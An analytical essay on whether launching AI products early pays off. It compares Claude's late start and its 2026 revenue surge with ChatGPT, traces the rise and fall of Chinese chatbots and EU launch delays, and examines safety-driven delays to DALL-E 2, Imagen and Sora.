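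Similarweb studied Claude's growth in detail before Anthropic sold shares to the public. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) gives the main estimates.

| Claude's use in one month | August 2025 | August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 148 million | 950 million | 6 times |
| Different visitors to the website | 16.8 million | 111 million | 7 times |
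| Returning visitors to the website | 10.4 million | 82.5 million | 8 times |
| People using the phone apps | 9.1 million | 157 million | 17 times |
| App downloads | 1.8 million | 17.7 million | 10 times |

More than three-quarters of the increase in website visits came between January and April 2026, when the monthly total went from 203 million to 824 million. It leveled off at around 950 million in May. Like Gemini's late surge, this jump was too sudden to be explained by ChatGPT's head start gradually wearing off, so something must have changed in early 2026 that had little to do with what happened in 2022.

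The Super Bowl commercials and the dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, both in February 2026, are the obvious possible causes of the gain between January and April. Just over half of the gain came in March, right after the dispute, which suggests that the dispute mattered more. Rijo reported that only 0.46 percent of visits came from paid online advertising, while 73.6 percent came from people who went straight to Claude's address. The commercials could still be a cause, because someone who sees one on television and then types in the address counts as a direct visitor.

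The share of new users still using Claude's website after six months also rose, from 25 to 45 percent. If users left at a constant rate, half of a new group would be gone after three months at the lower figure and after about five at the higher one. But people tend to leave early or not at all, so the difference in lasting users is probably larger than a constant rate would imply. Similarweb's data ended in August 2026, so its six-month figure covers only people who joined by February, before the largest wave of new users arrived. Visits held steady through the summer, though, so either most of that wave stayed or other people replaced those who left.

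In earlier years, Claude lost three-quarters of its new users within six months, which is a reason to doubt that launching first would have won it a permanent audience. But in late 2022 those users would have had few other chatbots to switch to, and some would have formed the habits with Claude that people formed with ChatGPT instead. ChatGPT's users visit more often than Claude's, and Similarweb attributes this to experience, since most of them have used its site since 2022 or 2023 and most of Claude's users started in 2026. This is about the most direct evidence in the usage data of the effect of ChatGPT's head start, though heavier users may simply prefer ChatGPT.

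Even after its best year, Claude had only about one-sixth of ChatGPT's web visits. Anthropic therefore still lacked the consumer position that an earlier launch might have given it, although its smaller budget may explain some of the gap.

### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its consumer audience in 2025. Its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of the year, $2 billion at the end of March and $3 billion at the end of May. Alex Clayton of the investment firm Meritech said he had studied more than 200 software companies that had gone public and had never seen such growth, according to Mediafax. Most of the revenue came from businesses that paid to use Anthropic's models, and code generation was a key reason they did.

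By autumn 2025, Anthropic was aiming for a revenue run rate of $9 billion at the end of the year and $20 to $26 billion in 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*. Its run rate reached $47 billion in May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, and $65 billion at the end of July, according to Hindustan Times.

The prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, before selling shares, gives the revenue the company booked, which is a useful check on these run rates. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* lists that revenue for each year. The table compares it with estimates for OpenAI from Mediafax, DonanımHaber and Hindustan Times.

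| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's revenue as a share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.7 billion | 10% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | About $13 billion, as planned late that year | 35% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | – | – |
| Summer 2026, run rate | $65 billion | About $40 billion, as reported by the press | About 160% |

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 47 percent more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That puts the second quarter at about $11.5 billion and the first at about $4.7 billion, slightly more than in all of 2025. Annualized, second-quarter revenue is $46 billion, very close to the run rate for May, so the run rates Anthropic announced seem to have been accurate.

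The comparison with OpenAI is less certain, since OpenAI had not published a prospectus and the two companies may count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic may also have lost its lead, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that it struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter. Still, Anthropic had a tenth of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and had at least matched it two years later. In an earlier interview that Fortune quoted, Amodei called it "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic would pass OpenAI's revenue within a year.

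Anthropic earned more than OpenAI from selling programmers and businesses access to its models through an API, but far less from everything else. In late 2025 DonanımHaber reported that Anthropic expected $3.8 billion in API revenue that year, about twice the $1.8 billion forecast for OpenAI. Subtracting these amounts from each company's total revenue leaves OpenAI with about $11 billion, presumably most of it from ChatGPT, and Anthropic with less than $1 billion.

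### Why Anthropic recovered

Programming was probably the most important cause of Anthropic's later growth. In May 2025 Anthropic made Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, generally available, and its annual revenue soon rose from $400 million to $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's progress in coding and cybersecurity had attracted new business customers by June 2026. Releasing a chatbot in 2022 could have brought in money and feedback for better models, but it would not have produced Claude Code that year, because models were still too weak to do much programming on their own. An earlier release might even have slowed the work if millions of free users had taken up Anthropic's computing power and the time of its small staff.

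Businesses also adopted AI later than consumers did. Mediafax reported that many were still experimenting with it in the spring of 2025 and had not introduced it widely. Anthropic's delay made it miss the start of the consumer chatbot market in late 2022, but it was well prepared for the market among large companies, which was still at an early stage more than two years later. This would explain why Anthropic could be so far behind with consumers and ahead with businesses.

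By late 2026 Anthropic itself had a large group of established customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reported that more than 11,900 of them had each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year before. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reported. Customers from a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold. If total revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period, as it did between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, those existing customers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the later revenue. They may not stay, however, since software that calls one model through an API can often call another.

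Cloud companies gave Anthropic a way to reach these buyers. In September 2023 Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion, and in November 2024 it promised another $4 billion. It also supplied computing power and sold Claude through its cloud service. Google's cloud service offers Claude too. A business that already rents computers from Amazon can add Claude without finding a new supplier, much as an Android user can start using Gemini without choosing a chatbot. ChatGPT's success may have helped Anthropic get these deals, because Microsoft had OpenAI's models to sell and its competitors needed a strong model of their own. If Claude had become famous first, a cloud company might have invested sooner, but perhaps only in exchange for the exclusive right to sell Claude.

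The 2026 advertising campaign depended on Claude being the smaller rival. Anthropic could promise a chatbot without ads partly because it had few free users to support and earned most of its money from businesses. If it had launched first and gained hundreds of millions of free users, it would have had the same costs as OpenAI and might well have shown them ads.

The Pentagon dispute brought in consumers but lost Anthropic government business. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk to national security". Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its refusal had cost it revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). A court ruled largely in favor of Anthropic's legal challenge in August, but in September an appeals court upheld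 a separate supply-chain designation, Financial Express reported.

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 had little to do with the dispute. It may have affected how the public reacted, because people who knew that Anthropic had once held back a product for safety had more reason to believe its refusal was sincere. But most people who downloaded Claude that spring had probably never heard of the 2022 decision. The dispute is stronger evidence that some consumers will reward a visible stand on principle than that they will reward a quiet delay, which few notice.

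### If Claude had come first

If Anthropic had released Claude in August 2022, it could have become the household name, and people might have said "Claude" for several years when they meant any chatbot. By Perrigo's account, Anthropic's staff were in awe of Claude when they finished training it. ChatGPT's success as a modest free preview suggests that Anthropic would not have needed a large marketing budget. Investors would probably have followed, as Microsoft did with OpenAI, and the collapse of FTX would have mattered much less to a company with the most talked-about product in the world.

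The first argument against this is that Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to serve many users. It had announced about $704 million in funding by then, from its rounds of 2021 and 2022, and it needed much of that for training and research. OpenAI already had a partner in Microsoft, while Anthropic's deal with Amazon was more than a year away. Even in 2024, Anthropic's gross margin was minus 94 percent, meaning that it spent $1.94 to deliver each dollar of sales, and free users would have brought in no sales. A sudden rush of them might have forced Anthropic to limit access or open a waiting list, and a waiting list worked poorly for Bing Chat.

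OpenAI would also have responded quickly. It already had the models behind ChatGPT and was preparing GPT-4 by the autumn. Claude's head start might therefore have lasted only weeks or months before a larger and richer company released something as good. Anthropic might then have lost its market to a better-funded follower, as other pioneers have, although it would have been in a stronger position than most of them if it had used its fame to raise money in the meantime.

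Anthropic could also have released Claude to a limited number of businesses in the autumn of 2022, as it did the following March. That would have brought in revenue and feedback without many free users to serve. It would have done less than a public launch to make Anthropic known, and it might have alarmed competitors nearly as much. The compromise might have suited a company that held Claude back only for testing, but not one that feared setting off a race.

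If an earlier launch would have given Anthropic the same revenue as OpenAI, the delay cost it roughly $3.3 billion in revenue in 2024 and $8.4 billion in 2025. This estimate is high, because OpenAI also had more money, more staff and a larger partner, and the delay did not cause all of those differences. Even so, the total of $11.7 billion is less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Perrigo's figure of "billions of dollars" is therefore believable, and Anthropic recovered from a loss of that size.

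Few start-ups would have had Anthropic's chance to recover from a late release. Anthropic found investors after FTX collapsed, and it turned out to be very good at the kind of AI that businesses wanted most. Inflection also released its chatbot late but found no such market. Anthropic's recovery shows that a late start-up can catch up in revenue, but a company deciding whether to wait cannot count on a second market opening just as its products are ready.

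Some of the cost may also be permanent, even though Anthropic recovered its market position. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, when they valued OpenAI at about $300 billion, so Anthropic had to sell a larger share of itself for each dollar it raised than OpenAI did. When Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, The Tech Portal reported. Earlier success might have let the founders and employees keep more of that value. The founders kept control through a special share that gives them 50.1 percent of the votes, so they can still hold back a model if other shareholders object.

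## China and Europe, where chatbots arrived in a different order

ChatGPT came first in most of the world, so worldwide figures cannot show what would have happened otherwise. China and the European Union are useful exceptions. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, so Chinese companies could go first there. In the EU, ChatGPT was available from the start, but Google and Anthropic opened their chatbots months later than in Britain. Regulation and commercial choices caused these differences, not extra safety testing, so they can show the effect of being late but not of being cautious.

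### Baidu's head start

Baidu, the owner of China's best-known search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, before any other large Chinese technology company showed one. At first, people had to join a waiting list to use it. In August, new Chinese rules began to require a security assessment for public chatbots, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August. Several smaller companies opened theirs at about the same time. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also launched its chatbot Doubao in August, according to Chow, in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*. Baidu therefore had almost no lead in opening a chatbot to the general public, despite having presented its own five months earlier.

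By Baidu's own count, Ernie Bot had 100 million users at the end of 2023, 200 million in April 2024 and 430 million that November. These seem to be cumulative totals, which would include someone who tried Ernie Bot once in 2023 and never came back, so they are a poor measure of how many users Baidu kept.

### The apps that passed Ernie Bot

The research firm QuestMobile estimates how many people in China use each AI app at least once a month. It counts only standalone apps built around a large model, and leaves out AI features inside other apps and assistants that come with a phone. The table combines QuestMobile's figures as reported by Chow, Parameter, CIW's *China’s AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger* and ITHome's *报告称红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包，成为抖音集团第二大应用* (2026). The figures marked "about" are calculated from the yearly growth rates that CIW and ITHome give.

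| Month | Doubao | DeepSeek | Qwen | People using any such app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About 140 million | About 163 million | About 3 million | About 269 million |
| August 2025 | 157 million | – | – | – |
| September 2025 | 172 million | – | – | About 300 million |
| March 2026 | 345 million | 127 million | 166 million | 440 million |
| June 2026 | 382 million | 130 million | 167 million | 499 million |
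| September 2026 | 419 million | – | – | 546 million |

The last Doubao figure may not be fully comparable with the others. ITHome calls it a total "after removing duplicates", while UDN's *超越豆包！紅果短劇用戶9月達4.3億 躍居抖音集團第二大App* (2026) counts it as ordinary monthly users. The two counts are probably close, because Douyin has the same 1.029 billion users in this report and in QuestMobile's June ranking.

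Baidu is missing from the table because none of its apps made QuestMobile's top ten in June 2026. Kimi, in ninth place, had 7.3 million users, according to HK01's *內地AI原生APP用戶量排行｜DeepSeek未進前二 冠軍月活用戶近4億*, so Ernie's app must have had fewer. Less than two years earlier, Baidu had claimed 430 million users for the chatbot.

Doubao, which now holds the first place that Ernie Bot once had, was behind DeepSeek in June 2025 but regained the lead by August. DeepSeek's app had become famous only in January 2025. In June 2025, about half of the people who used standalone AI apps used Doubao. That proportion rose to 78 percent by March 2026 and has stayed at around 77 percent since. These figures are not market shares, because many people use several apps, but they suggest that Doubao's position grew much stronger more than two years after its launch.

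Qwen, from the online retailer Alibaba, is the clearest example of a late app that gained a very large audience. Few people had used Alibaba's earlier chatbot app. Alibaba launched the Qwen app in November 2025, more than two years after Doubao, and during the Lunar New Year holiday it gave free takeaway food and drinks to people who ordered through the app. More than 73.5 million people used Qwen on 7 February, as the promotion was taking off, according to QuestMobile data reported by Michigan Public (2026). Doubao had 100 million daily users over the holiday, according to Fortune (2026). Qwen gained 126 million monthly users between January and March, according to World Journal's *月活暴漲40倍 阿里千問APP用戶增長最多* (2026).

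Qwen gained only about 1 million users over the next three months, while Doubao gained 37 million. Alibaba's spending had quickly brought Qwen a large audience, which did not collapse when the promotion ended, but so far it has not made using Qwen a daily habit. In September 2026 the average user opened Qwen fewer than 20 times, compared with 72 times for Doubao, according to Sina's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026).

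### Why Baidu's lead did not last

The number of people using standalone AI apps rose by 82 percent in the year to September 2026, or about 5 percent a month. In the earlier model of a fading lead, growth that fast alone halves a lead in about 14 months. Most people who use these apps in China today had not yet chosen one when Baidu was ahead.

From November 2023, Baidu also charged 59.9 yuan a month (about $8), a high price by local standards, for the version of Ernie Bot with its strongest model, while Doubao was free. Baidu dropped the charge in 2025, after DeepSeek had released a strong model that was free to use. By then people had little reason to go back to Ernie Bot, since its competitors were free too.

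The quality of competing products is harder to separate from their price. DeepSeek's R1 model, published on 20 January 2025, was about as good at mathematics and science as OpenAI's o1, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Developers paid $0.55 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for R1 and $15 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Fortune attributes ByteDance's success to product design and its experience with consumer apps. The usage figures fit that explanation, since Ernie's users, like Qwen's, open the app fewer than 20 times a month. But those figures are from 2026, when Ernie Bot had fallen far behind and its most enthusiastic users may already have left.

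Baidu already had a large audience. Its main app had 640 million monthly users in QuestMobile's June 2026 ranking, according to ifeng's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). ByteDance had over a billion on Douyin, and Alibaba could connect Qwen to its shopping app Taobao and to Alipay, the payment app owned by its affiliate Ant Group. World Journal reports the view that these connections made Qwen easier to start using and useful for more things. But a large existing audience was not enough, as with Microsoft's Copilot. Tencent owns WeChat, the most popular app in China with 1.15 billion monthly users, yet its chatbot Yuanbao had only 50 million.

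The ranking may overstate Baidu's losses. Parameter reports that AI features inside existing Chinese apps, including Baidu's, reach far more people than standalone apps do. Someone who uses Baidu's AI in its search app does not count as a user of a standalone chatbot. Across all its apps, Baidu had 1.09 billion users in September 2026, only 1.8 percent fewer than a year before. By this measure, its failure to keep a leading chatbot did not drive people away from its other products.

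Unlike ChatGPT, Ernie Bot never had months as the only well-known chatbot that anyone could use. In the terms of older research on pioneers, it was the first to show the product but not the leader when most people began to choose one. Its decline is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's lead would fade. Qwen's growth is more directly relevant to the effect of waiting, because Alibaba found a large audience although Doubao was already well established. Few companies, however, could afford the same promotion.

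### DeepSeek's burst of fame

DeepSeek, which is affiliated with a Chinese hedge fund, had no search engine or shopping app to promote its chatbot. It became known around the world in January 2025 because its R1 model was cheap and nearly as good as the best American models. That February it received 12.1 percent of worldwide visits to the main chatbot websites, according to Momentic. Its share fell to 6.3 percent by May. In September 2026 it was 3.4 percent, or 356 million visits, Infobae reported.

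If DeepSeek's lasting share is about 3.5 percent, the temporary part of its share fell from 8.6 percentage points in February 2025 to 2.8 in May. That gives a half-life of less than two months, compared with estimates of 5 to 28 months for ChatGPT's lead in the same kind of data. Trying a new chatbot because everyone is talking about it evidently creates much less of a habit than using one for years. DeepSeek's monthly visits have been fairly stable since, and in October 2026 they were 5 percent higher than a year earlier.

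DeepSeek kept its users much better in countries where it faced less American competition. In September 2026, 44.5 percent of its web visits came from China, 10.9 percent from Russia and only 5.5 percent from the United States. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not officially offer their chatbots in China or Russia. DeepSeek received 73 percent of the visits from China to the seven chatbots Momentic compares and 32 percent of those from Russia, but no more than 2.6 percent of those from any of the other 16 countries Momentic lists.

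In China DeepSeek also had to compete with Doubao and Qwen, and the number of people using its app fell by 20 percent in the year to June 2026. But the average time each user spent on it rose. In September the average was 137 minutes, slightly more than Doubao's users spent on Doubao. The rise may be because the people least interested in DeepSeek left first, which raises the average even if nobody changes their habits.

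Counts of web visits and app users leave out some of DeepSeek's reach because R1 is an open-weight model. DeepSeek published the numbers that make up the trained model, so other companies can run it on their own computers and offer it to customers who may never visit DeepSeek's site. This might satisfy a company that wants its technology to spread, but the company earns nothing directly from most of that use.

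### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order for OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in the country, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices and an age check. More than three years later, Italy is the only one of the 18 countries in Momentic's comparison where Gemini leads ChatGPT, with 44.8 percent of visits against 43.5 percent.

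The block is a poor explanation for Gemini's strength in Italy. Google did not open Bard there until July 2023, so Italians could not have switched to it in April. Gemini's worldwide share was still below 8 percent in May 2025, two years after the block ended. Gemini is also close to ChatGPT in Turkey, with 43.0 percent of visits to ChatGPT's 48.4 percent, and Turkey had no similar block. A more likely cause is something that happened in 2025 or 2026, such as Google sending people to Gemini from its other products.

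The block also did not delay ChatGPT's release, since Italians had already been able to use it for four months. Those who liked it only had to wait for it to return. At most, the block shows that a leading chatbot can be unavailable for a few weeks without losing its market. Even that might not hold today, because no rival was ready to take ChatGPT's place at the time.

### Later launches in the European Union

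The later launches of Bard and Claude give a better test. Bard launched in the EU nearly four months later than in Britain, and Claude's public website ten months later. Canada got Google's chatbot even later, in February 2024, and Claude that June. If lateness did lasting damage, Gemini and Claude should both have smaller shares in the EU and Canada than in Britain. The table shows Similarweb's estimates for September 2026, as Momentic reports them.

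| Country | Google's chatbot opened | Claude's website opened | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | March 2023 | July 2023 | 68.2% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| France | July 2023 | May 2024 | 62.5% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Germany | July 2023 | May 2024 | 62.6% | 21.5% | 9.8% |
| Spain | July 2023 | May 2024 | 55.0% | 29.7% | 10.0% |
| Italy | July 2023 | May 2024 | 43.5% | 44.8% | 7.8% |
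| Canada | February 2024 | June 2024 | 64.3% | 19.3% | 11.6% |

In every country that got Gemini later than Britain did, its share is higher than in Britain. Any harm from the extra months must have been small enough for other influences to mask, though this doesn't show that being late helped. Google also brought AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, to Italy and Germany only in March 2025, ten months after Britain, according to publishers whose complaint the Italian regulator AGCOM cites. Even after that delay, Gemini's share in both countries was still higher than in Britain.

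Claude's share is lower in all four EU countries than in Britain, which looks more like the effect of a late start. But France is only one point behind Britain, and the four countries' shares span more than four points even though they all got Claude at the same time. Most of Claude's growth came in 2026, when it was available in all of these countries. Its Super Bowl commercials and its dispute with the Pentagon probably got more attention in English-speaking countries, which could explain much of the difference. Claude's highest share in Momentic's comparison, 15.5 percent, is in Australia.

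The web analytics company Statcounter publishes regional figures, but only for clicks from chatbots to other websites. *AI Chatbot Statistics 2026* (Lubianytska, 2026) gives the results for September 2026. ChatGPT had 79.0 percent of these clicks in Europe and 74.2 percent in North America, Gemini had 12.7 and 14.6 percent, and Claude had 1.4 and 1.7 percent. The two late chatbots, Gemini and Claude, had slightly smaller shares in Europe, as one would expect if the delay had done lasting harm.

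Differences of this size mean little, however, because Statcounter's figures move so much. ChatGPT's share in Europe had been 70.8 percent in April, according to DemandSage's *AI Chatbot Statistics 2026 [Market Share & Trends]* (2026), so it changed by 8 points in five months. Microsoft's Copilot had 11 percent in Europe in 2025 and only 4.5 percent worldwide, according to ITdaily's *ChatGPT Crushes Other Chatbots (in Market Share)*. Europeans could use Copilot before Bard or Claude, which might have helped it. If so, the benefit did not last, because by September 2026 Copilot had 3.2 percent in Europe, about half its share in North America. Statcounter also counts Britain as part of Europe, so its figures combine countries that got Bard and Claude at different times.

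The available data cannot show whether launching late in Europe reduced Bard's and Claude's market shares there. Statcounter's chatbot figures begin in March 2025, 20 months after Bard reached the EU and ten months after Claude did. A loss that lasted about a year would have ended, or nearly ended, before then. To detect one, researchers would need monthly figures for Britain and individual EU countries from 2023 onward, to check whether Gemini's share started lower in the EU than in Britain and then caught up.

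## Image and video generators held back for safety

OpenAI released ChatGPT before its rivals released their chatbots, but it was slower with images and video. In 2022 it kept its image generator, DALL-E 2, behind a waiting list while competitors opened theirs to everyone. In 2024 it showed its video generator, Sora, almost ten months before releasing it. Comparing OpenAI's own releases avoids some of the differences between firms that complicate comparing it with Google or Anthropic.

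### DALL-E 2 and its rivals

DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI previewed it in April 2022 to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. On 18 May, OpenAI said it would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). It began inviting a million people on 20 July (OpenAI, 2022, *DALL·E now available in beta*) and dropped the waiting list on 28 September.

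OpenAI feared that people would use DALL-E 2 for disinformation, such as fake pictures of the war in Ukraine, according to Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022). It also worried that its servers would fail if too many people used the system at once, and it limited early testers to 50 images a day. The delay was therefore partly for safety and partly due to limited computing power.

OpenAI used the time to make its filters for violent, sexual and political images more accurate, and to block uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. In May, Jang reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the images that people downloaded or shared, and that reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those as violations. Confirmed violations therefore made up at most about one image in 6,700. But OpenAI had chosen these users carefully and asked them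 not to share realistic faces, so the public might have broken the rules more often.

Midjourney, a company with about ten employees, opened its image generator to the public in July. The Decoder reported that summer that it had several hundred thousand customers, although its pictures were less detailed and less realistic than DALL-E 2's. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI and its partners published Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that people could run on their own computers. It needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, so the company did not need server capacity for every user.

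Google was more cautious than any of them. On 23 May it presented Imagen, an image generator. 9to5Google (2022) reported that human raters preferred it to DALL-E 2 in side-by-side comparisons. Google Research decided not to release the code or a public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse. The comparisons came from Google's own research, so they are weaker evidence of Imagen's quality than a public comparison would have been.

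### Who led a year later

The table combines the companies' early user counts with two outside estimates from 2023. The image totals come from Everypixel Journal's *People Are Creating an Average of 34 Million Images Per Day*, and the website figures come from Similarweb, as reported in MSPoweruser's *27 Fascinating AI Art Statistics*.

| Image generator | Public launch | Early users | Images made by August 2023 | Website visitors, May 2023 |
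|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | July 2022 | Several hundred thousand | 964 million | 35.5 million |
| Stable Diffusion | 22 August 2022 | – | 12.6 billion | 3.9 million |
| DALL-E 2 | 28 September 2022 | 1.5 million | 916 million | 21.7 million |
| Adobe Firefly | March 2023 | – | 1 billion | – |

Stable Diffusion was probably the most widely used model, but its total is very uncertain. Most of those images come from other companies' services and from versions that users modified, and Everypixel Journal estimated their output partly by assuming that people used them much as they used Midjourney. The DALL-E 2 total is OpenAI's September 2022 figure of 2 million images a day multiplied over 15 months. That rate is far too high for the first weeks, when few people had access, and too low for November 2022, when OpenAI reported 4 million a day.

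Midjourney was the most successful business. Around September 2023, The Decoder's *Midjourney generates $200 million in revenue and adds Web support with v6* described Midjourney as the market leader and DALL-E as "completely obsolete". Midjourney had 14.8 million registered users on the chat platform Discord, up from 2 million a year earlier. Clark reported in *Discord's Midjourney Deal Could Supercharge Its Revenue* that it was also profitable.

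### What the waiting list cost OpenAI

Many people were still willing to try DALL-E when OpenAI dropped its waiting list. Its users doubled over the next five weeks, from 1.5 million to more than 3 million, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) and *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). On the day the list was dropped, an online commenter quoted in the blog post *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) had written that DALL-E had "missed the boat".

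The waiting list also left OpenAI less far behind its competitors than the length of the wait suggests. DALL-E 2 opened to everyone two or three months after Midjourney and 37 days after Stable Diffusion, and over a million people had been able to join before then. OpenAI then took another year to introduce its next image model, DALL-E 3, described in an October 2023 system card. By then Midjourney had reached version 5.2, and The Decoder credits Midjourney's success to quick updates and a dramatic improvement in quality. OpenAI's year without a new model seems to explain DALL-E's decline better than the waiting list does.

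The two causes may be connected. Midjourney charged its users and spent much of its revenue on computing power, so customers who joined while DALL-E 2 was closed helped pay for better versions of Midjourney. OpenAI had also spent months showing the public what image generators could do before most people could use DALL-E 2. Some people excited by its pictures presumably went to Midjourney because they could use it.

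Price does not explain why Midjourney overtook DALL-E 2. Midjourney charged $10 to $120 a month, while OpenAI gave each user 15 free requests a month and sold 115 more for $15, or about 13 cents each. Stable Diffusion may well owe much of its popularity to price, since anyone with a suitable graphics card could use it without paying for each picture. DALL-E 2's ban on depicting real people and political subjects may also have driven users away, but it would have had the same effect if OpenAI had opened the system in April.

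OpenAI might have needed a waiting list even without safety concerns, because its computing power was limited. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, began buying graphics cards in bulk in 2021 because he expected a shortage, which probably helped his company open sooner.

Midjourney's revenue is a rough upper limit on what OpenAI lost in the paid market. Midjourney was making about $200 million a year in 2023 and reportedly $300 million in 2024, according to Pillay (2025). If OpenAI would otherwise have earned all of that, its loss in 2024 equaled about 8 percent of its revenue that year, which is a lot of money but an amount OpenAI could easily survive without.

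### Sora's ten months

OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February 2024 with clips of up to a minute, far beyond what most people had seen a computer generate. In *Sora*, OpenAI said it would first give the system to red teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful results, and to some artists and filmmakers. It also admitted that Sora made mistakes, such as showing a person biting a cookie without leaving a bite mark.

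Sora had no release date because OpenAI did not want to take safety risks in a year with many elections and because the model was not technically ready, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack*. The February version reportedly took more than ten minutes to make a clip, and the filmmaker Patrick Cederberg had to generate hundreds to get a usable one, The Decoder wrote that September. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, later said that the company still had to perfect the model, "get safety/impersonation/other things right, and scale compute", Digital Trends reported.

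The *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a second round of outside testing that OpenAI began in September. Testers in nine countries examined more than 15,000 generations. They found that medical or science-fiction settings could weaken the protections against sexual content, and OpenAI added further protections before the public could exploit these faults.

It is unclear how much this work delayed the release. OpenAI was also preparing a much faster version, Sora Turbo, which it released to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December. The testing may have added up to three months if Turbo was ready before it ended, but may have added no time otherwise. The release came five weeks after the US presidential election, which fits the concern Bloomberg had reported but does not confirm it.

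Runway, the start-up Luma and others released competing products during those ten months, as did the maker of the Chinese video generator Kling. Xataka On's *OpenAI Is in Trouble Again as Initial Excitement Wanes for Sora* (2024) noted that the delay had given users time to explore alternatives. VentureBeat reported mixed reactions when Sora came out. One filmmaker complained that most of its clips were unusable and did not follow the request, while the podcaster Ed Krassenstein called the model "amazing".

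By December people could compare Sora with products they already used, whereas in February they could only watch its best clips. OpenAI lost the advantage of novelty by waiting. Releasing the February version would have preserved only part of that advantage, because it was too slow to serve many people and might have disappointed those it did serve.

### A popular app that lost its audience

OpenAI tried again on 30 September 2025 with an improved model, Sora 2, and a phone app for making and sharing videos. OpenAI admitted users by invitation at first and did not let them upload videos or realistic pictures of people, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. The app reached first place in Apple's US App Store and got its first million downloads faster than ChatGPT did, according to iDrop News' *Sora-ry, Not Sorry* (2026). It found an audience quickly despite its late start and cautious rollout.

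OpenAI found it harder to keep that audience. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* estimates that monthly downloads fell from 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February, and that the app had only about 5 million monthly users. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that the company closed the app and website on 26 April and scheduled the API to close on 24 September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), OpenAI's partnership with Disney, which had agreed to license characters and take a $1 billion stake in the company, also ended.

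According to The Decoder, the lack of users was probably decisive, since OpenAI would hardly have closed a fast-growing app. Cost also mattered. Sora used a lot of computing power that OpenAI wanted for other products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and the company was moving toward sales to businesses. Sacra puts the cost of video generation at $15 million a day and about $1.30 per ten-second clip. Those figures imply more than 11 million clips a day, which seems high for an app with 5 million monthly users, even if people also made videos on the website and through the API.

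The 2024 delay is at most an indirect cause of Sora's closure. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) cites industry sources who said Sora had fallen behind competing models. An earlier release might have given OpenAI more feedback to improve it. But it would not have made videos cheap to produce or given OpenAI an audience like that of Instagram or TikTok, where, Sacra notes, most people watched AI videos. People use those apps partly because so many others post there, so the apps' head start probably mattered more than the few months that Runway or Kling had over Sora.

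### Image tools inside ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI became a major competitor in the image market again on 25 March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. More than 130 million people used it in the first week and made over 700 million images, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. That was almost nine times as many users as Midjourney had registered in its first year or so. Many ChatGPT users redrew photographs in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

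Lazzaro (2025), in *OpenAI and Microsoft add new image generation and AI agent features*, argued that OpenAI's ability to offer a feature to hundreds of millions of existing users gave it an edge over smaller rivals. The feature also attracted new users, and at one point ChatGPT gained a million in an hour (Engadget, *ChatGPT gained one million new users in an hour today*, 2025). Demand was so high that OpenAI delayed access for non-paying users, so computing power was again a limit, this time without a safety delay.

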